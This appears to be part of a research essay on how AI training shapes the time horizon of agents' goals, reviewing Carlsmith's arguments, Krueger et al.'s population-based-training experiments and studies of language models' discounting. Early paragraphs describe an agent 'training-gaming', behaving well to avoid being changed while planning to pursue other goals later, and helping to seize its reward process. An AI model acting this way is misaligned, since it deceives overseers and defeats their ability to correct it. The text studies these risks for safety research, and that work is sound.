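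A policy could learn a longer-term goal even without training pressure towards one. Suppose training rewards an agent for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. An agent that wants "as many coins as possible in ten minutes" would do well, and so might one that wants "as many coins as possible, ever". Both goals produce the same behaviour and the same reward as long as collecting quickly is also the best way to collect in the long run. Carlsmith's analogy is evolution, which has never selected for effects a trillion years away, yet some people try to influence the very distant future.

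The main pressure against a longer-term goal is that pursuing it sometimes reduces reward. If the agent passes up coins now to build a mine that will produce coins in an hour, training discourages that choice. But this works only if the agent acts on the longer-term goal during training. An agent that collects coins quickly to avoid being changed, and plans to build the mine later, loses no reward. Carlsmith calls this behaviour *training-gaming*. Training is also imprecise, so a goal that reduces reward only slightly could survive.

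Carlsmith then separates two ways of training an agent for long tasks. In one, the episodes are long. If they last a month, training directly pushes the agent to care about effects up to a month away. Even an agent that only wants reward within the episode then has a reason to help seize control of the reward process, if doing so would increase its reward before the episode ends. But a month is still far short of an unlimited horizon, and the argument that training gives no direct support to goals extending beyond the episode applies to month-long episodes as much as to five-minute ones.

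He nevertheless thinks that longer episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely. Training on them gives an agent more practice reasoning about distant consequences and better models of them, so less would have to change for it to pursue a distant goal. He also has an intuition that an agent trained to plan over a year is more likely to drop the time limit on its goals altogether than one trained to plan over five minutes, but he calls it hazy and doesn't know how to justify it.

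In the other case, the episodes are short, but someone grades the actions by their expected long-term results. A company that wants an agent to maximise next year's profit can't run many year-long episodes, so it might, as in MONA, reward decisions that look good for next year's profit. Carlsmith worries that this training could make the agent care about next year's profit, as the company intends. The actual profit never affects the updates, so the agent would then have a goal beyond the episode.

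The agent might instead learn only to please the grader, but an agent that sincerely pursues profit should score at least as well if the grader judges well and is hard to manipulate. Similarly, a good employee can do well in performance reviews without thinking about the boss. Carlsmith adds that the profit-seeking agent has less to gain from gaming its training, because pursuing profit already earns it a high reward.

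He expects some danger anyway, partly because forecasts are less detailed than outcomes. A grader may predict that a decision will probably make the company successful in three years but miss the harm it will do to others. A reward based on the actual result could reflect that harm, but training on the forecast alone can't distinguish a goal that avoids the harm from one that doesn't. How far ahead the grader looks, rather than the length of the episode, limits such a goal.

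Carlsmith shows that long goals are possible but does not estimate how likely training is to produce them. That depends largely on whether a goal with a time limit is harder for a network to learn than the same goal without one. "Maximise sales" is shorter than "maximise sales until midnight", and if training favours simple goals, it may leave out the deadline. Carlsmith doubts that simplicity favours a month over five minutes, or the reverse, but both of those goals have deadlines. On the other hand, training includes nothing that happens after an episode ends, so the network may never form a goal about that period.

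A longer horizon could also raise the reward within the episode. For example, a sales agent might get its reward every evening for all of the day's sales, but have come to care only about selling subscriptions. If it cares only about today's subscriptions, it neglects other products, and training corrects this. If it also cares about future subscriptions, it might sell everything now so that training leaves its preference alone. It would then earn more today, so an update that lengthened its horizon would raise the reward. Training could instead correct the preference itself, and the outcome presumably depends on which change is easier to make. The argument assumes that the agent understands its own training well.

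An agent that wants only today's reward could still act for the future as part of a bargain. For example, if a customer will buy something today only if the agent makes a binding commitment to provide a service next week, the agent has a reason to arrange that service. Long-range action is therefore not proof of a long-range goal.

Farquhar and colleagues note that agents trained myopically can still follow policies that work over longer horizons. They compare this to language models, which learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. Predicting human text requires continuing the writer's plan, so scoring a model on single tokens can teach it behaviour that spans a page.

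Carlsmith argues that training directly pressures a transformer to compute things at one token that help it predict later ones. Later positions can read what the network computed at earlier positions, and gradients from later predictions flow back into those earlier computations. So even if each token is called an episode, training still gives the model an incentive to look further ahead, apart from anything it picked up from human writers.

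### A selection loop around a short-sighted learner

Training with γ = 0 doesn't always produce short-sighted behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its past self, choosing at each step to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next step's reward by 1. The agent can't observe its earlier actions. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5.

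With any discount factor (γ) above 0.5, cooperating yields a higher discounted return than defecting. With γ = 0, the next step's reward doesn't count, so the agent should defect. Krueger and colleagues used a simple policy gradient method to train agents with γ = 0, and the agents almost always learned to defect, as intended.

The researchers then added an outer loop that used *population-based training*. In this method, many learners train in parallel. After every T steps, the outer loop ranked the learners by their reward on the last step only, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusted settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trained with γ = 0 on the same rewards as before.

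With large populations, the agents now often learned to cooperate. A learner that has been cooperating scores 0 on the last step, while one that has been defecting scores −0.5, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. The outer loop compares learners after the benefits of cooperation have arrived, so it doesn't need to predict them. Larger populations and more frequent copying both led to more cooperation.

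Cooperation emerged even at T = 1, where the outer loop covers no more time than the inner one. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copying relies on a correlation, because a policy that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago and is collecting the benefit. To separate this explanation from the effect of a longer time span, they replaced the copying with an outer policy gradient that adds up the rewards of the last T steps. This version produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1, as expected if the longer span caused it.

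Agents can learn to cooperate without an outer loop. *Q-learning*, which here estimates each action's immediate reward and usually takes the action with the higher estimate, also learned to cooperate 80–90% of the time in three of five runs (two of five in another set of plots, which Carlsmith reprints). An agent that mostly cooperates rarely tries defecting. When it switches, the first defection earns a high reward, but the following ones earn −0.5 each and lower the estimate for defecting again. The estimates for the two actions therefore stay close, and the agent keeps cooperating even though its updates use only immediate rewards.

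To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner enters that copy next, so the learner that cooperated gains no advantage in the ranking. This reduced cooperation to near the original level in most settings, but with ten learners and T = 1, cooperation still reached 20%.

The rotation didn't work well in a more complicated test, a toy news recommender that learned to predict clicks. Showing users a type of article made them more interested in it, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. With population-based training, the recommender's predictions improved faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. A recommender can improve its accuracy by making its audience more predictable, and population-based training selected for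 this even though nobody had changed the performance measure.

Each prisoner's dilemma agent had only one adjustable number, and Krueger and colleagues designed the task so that a learner would easily find the hidden incentive. The results show that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but they don't show that this problem is common in large training runs.

Most projects have some kind of outer loop of selection around training, because engineers compare runs and keep the best. The robot experiments that tried five discount factors ranked them by undiscounted total reward, and Agent57's meta-controller picks among its discount factors based on recent results. In both cases, selection used a longer horizon than some of the learners had. This selection pressure is probably weak, because keeping the best of 16 runs is a single choice, while gradient descent adjusts every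 parameter many thousands of times. Carlsmith also thinks outer loops may select much more weakly than the gradient updates inside them, depending on the details.

### Time preferences of language models

Researchers have begun to measure how language models trade early rewards against late ones, mostly by asking them. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offers a model a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 in 1 to 60 months. The later sum at which the model is indifferent gives its discount for that delay. The study fits exponential and hyperbolic curves to the results, leaving out models whose answers were too inconsistent to give a curve. GPT-4o's answers closely fit a hyperbola but not an exponential. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale.

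How patient a model is depends on how steep its discount curve is, and the studies disagree about that. *Utility Engineering* concludes that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but this doesn't follow from the shape of the curve alone. For example, a hyperbolic discounter who halves the value of a reward after one month gives a reward five years away a weight of 1/61, or 1.6%, while an exponential discounter who takes off 0.5% a month gives it 74%.

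*LLM economicus?* (2024) tested models on delays of one month to 50 years and found that all of them discounted more steeply than people. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices and a hyperbolic curve, 1/(1 + k × delay). Human control groups have a k of about 0.013 per day, so a reward loses half its value in about 77 days. The models' k was below 0.005, so a reward would take more than 200 days to lose half its value. The two studies used different models and different delays, so it isn't clear whether newer models are more patient or the results differ because the questions did.

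Some models may have no stable preference to measure. A consistent chooser should wait more often when the premium for waiting is larger and less often when the delay is longer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both and found that most models didn't follow this pattern, including several that reason before answering. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found that reasoning had no consistent effect, since it made a model with 4 billion parameters less patient and one with 8 billion more patient.

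They also tested whether models could respect a deadline. Each model chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, for someone with a stated time horizon. When that horizon was between one and five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model they studied most closely, still picked the ten-year option about half the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options and hardly at all on the size of the reward, so it wasn't weighing one option against the other. Among 30 models, only the strongest commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and the Claude models, were right at least 95% of the time. Some smaller Claude models reached that accuracy with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

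A model's choices also depend on how the question is worded. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) measured how much a model's choices change between prompts that stress the future and prompts that stress the present. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner chose later rewards when the prompt stressed the future. A preference that changes with the prompt may be the model's guess about what the user wants. *EconEvals* (2025) explicitly asks the model to choose on behalf of a user, and in some tests it also specifies the interest rate the model should use.

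Even perfectly consistent answers would be weak evidence of a motivational horizon. The model never receives the money, and a sensible answer depends on interest rates, so the questions partly test knowledge of finance. Stated patience can also differ from behaviour. The hyperbolic agent in the gym example would say at the start that the membership is worth buying, then not exercise. Behaviour can also show impatience without any survey questions, as it did when agents trained with GRPO submitted answers before they had finished reading.

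*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) comes closer to measuring behaviour. It adapts the marshmallow experiments, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for a better one, and analyses how many minutes a model waits. Because it estimates the chance of the model giving in at each minute, it can detect a model that starts waiting but later gives in, which a single question cannot do.

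Looking inside the network doesn't avoid these problems, because finding an accurate internal signal of time preference doesn't show that the signal affects the model's answers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Qwen3-4B-Instruct's internal activity, and the best one, at layer 26, distinguished short-term from long-term preference with 99.2% accuracy. Adding a fixed pattern to the activity at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, but the same intervention had much less effect at layer 26. This is also the model whose answers didn't account for deadlines half the time.

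None of these studies shows that reinforcement learning gave the models their time preferences. The models may simply have learned how people talk about money and delay. *Utility Engineering* hypothesizes that large models have similar values because of their pretraining data. Testing this for time preferences would require asking a model the same questions before and after reinforcement learning, and there seems to be no published comparison of this kind.

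The discount factor probably doesn't explain why some models appear more impatient than people and others much less so. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that nearly all software for training language models sets γ = 1 and that other values are rarely explored. If most of these models trained without discounting, the differences between them must have another cause. Training episodes also don't last for months or years, so the models can't have learned to wait that long by experiencing such delays.

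No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied γ, λ or episode length while training a language model and then measured what the model aims for. Researchers could measure the choices of several copies of one pretrained model, then train the copies on the same tasks with a different value of one setting for each. They could then offer each copy an option whose benefit would come only after the end of the longest training episode.

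The test would also have to separate motivation from ability. Copies trained on longer episodes might do better only because they had more practice at long tasks. To measure the motivational horizon, the test should make both options equally easy to carry out and give the agent no instructions about how far ahead to look.
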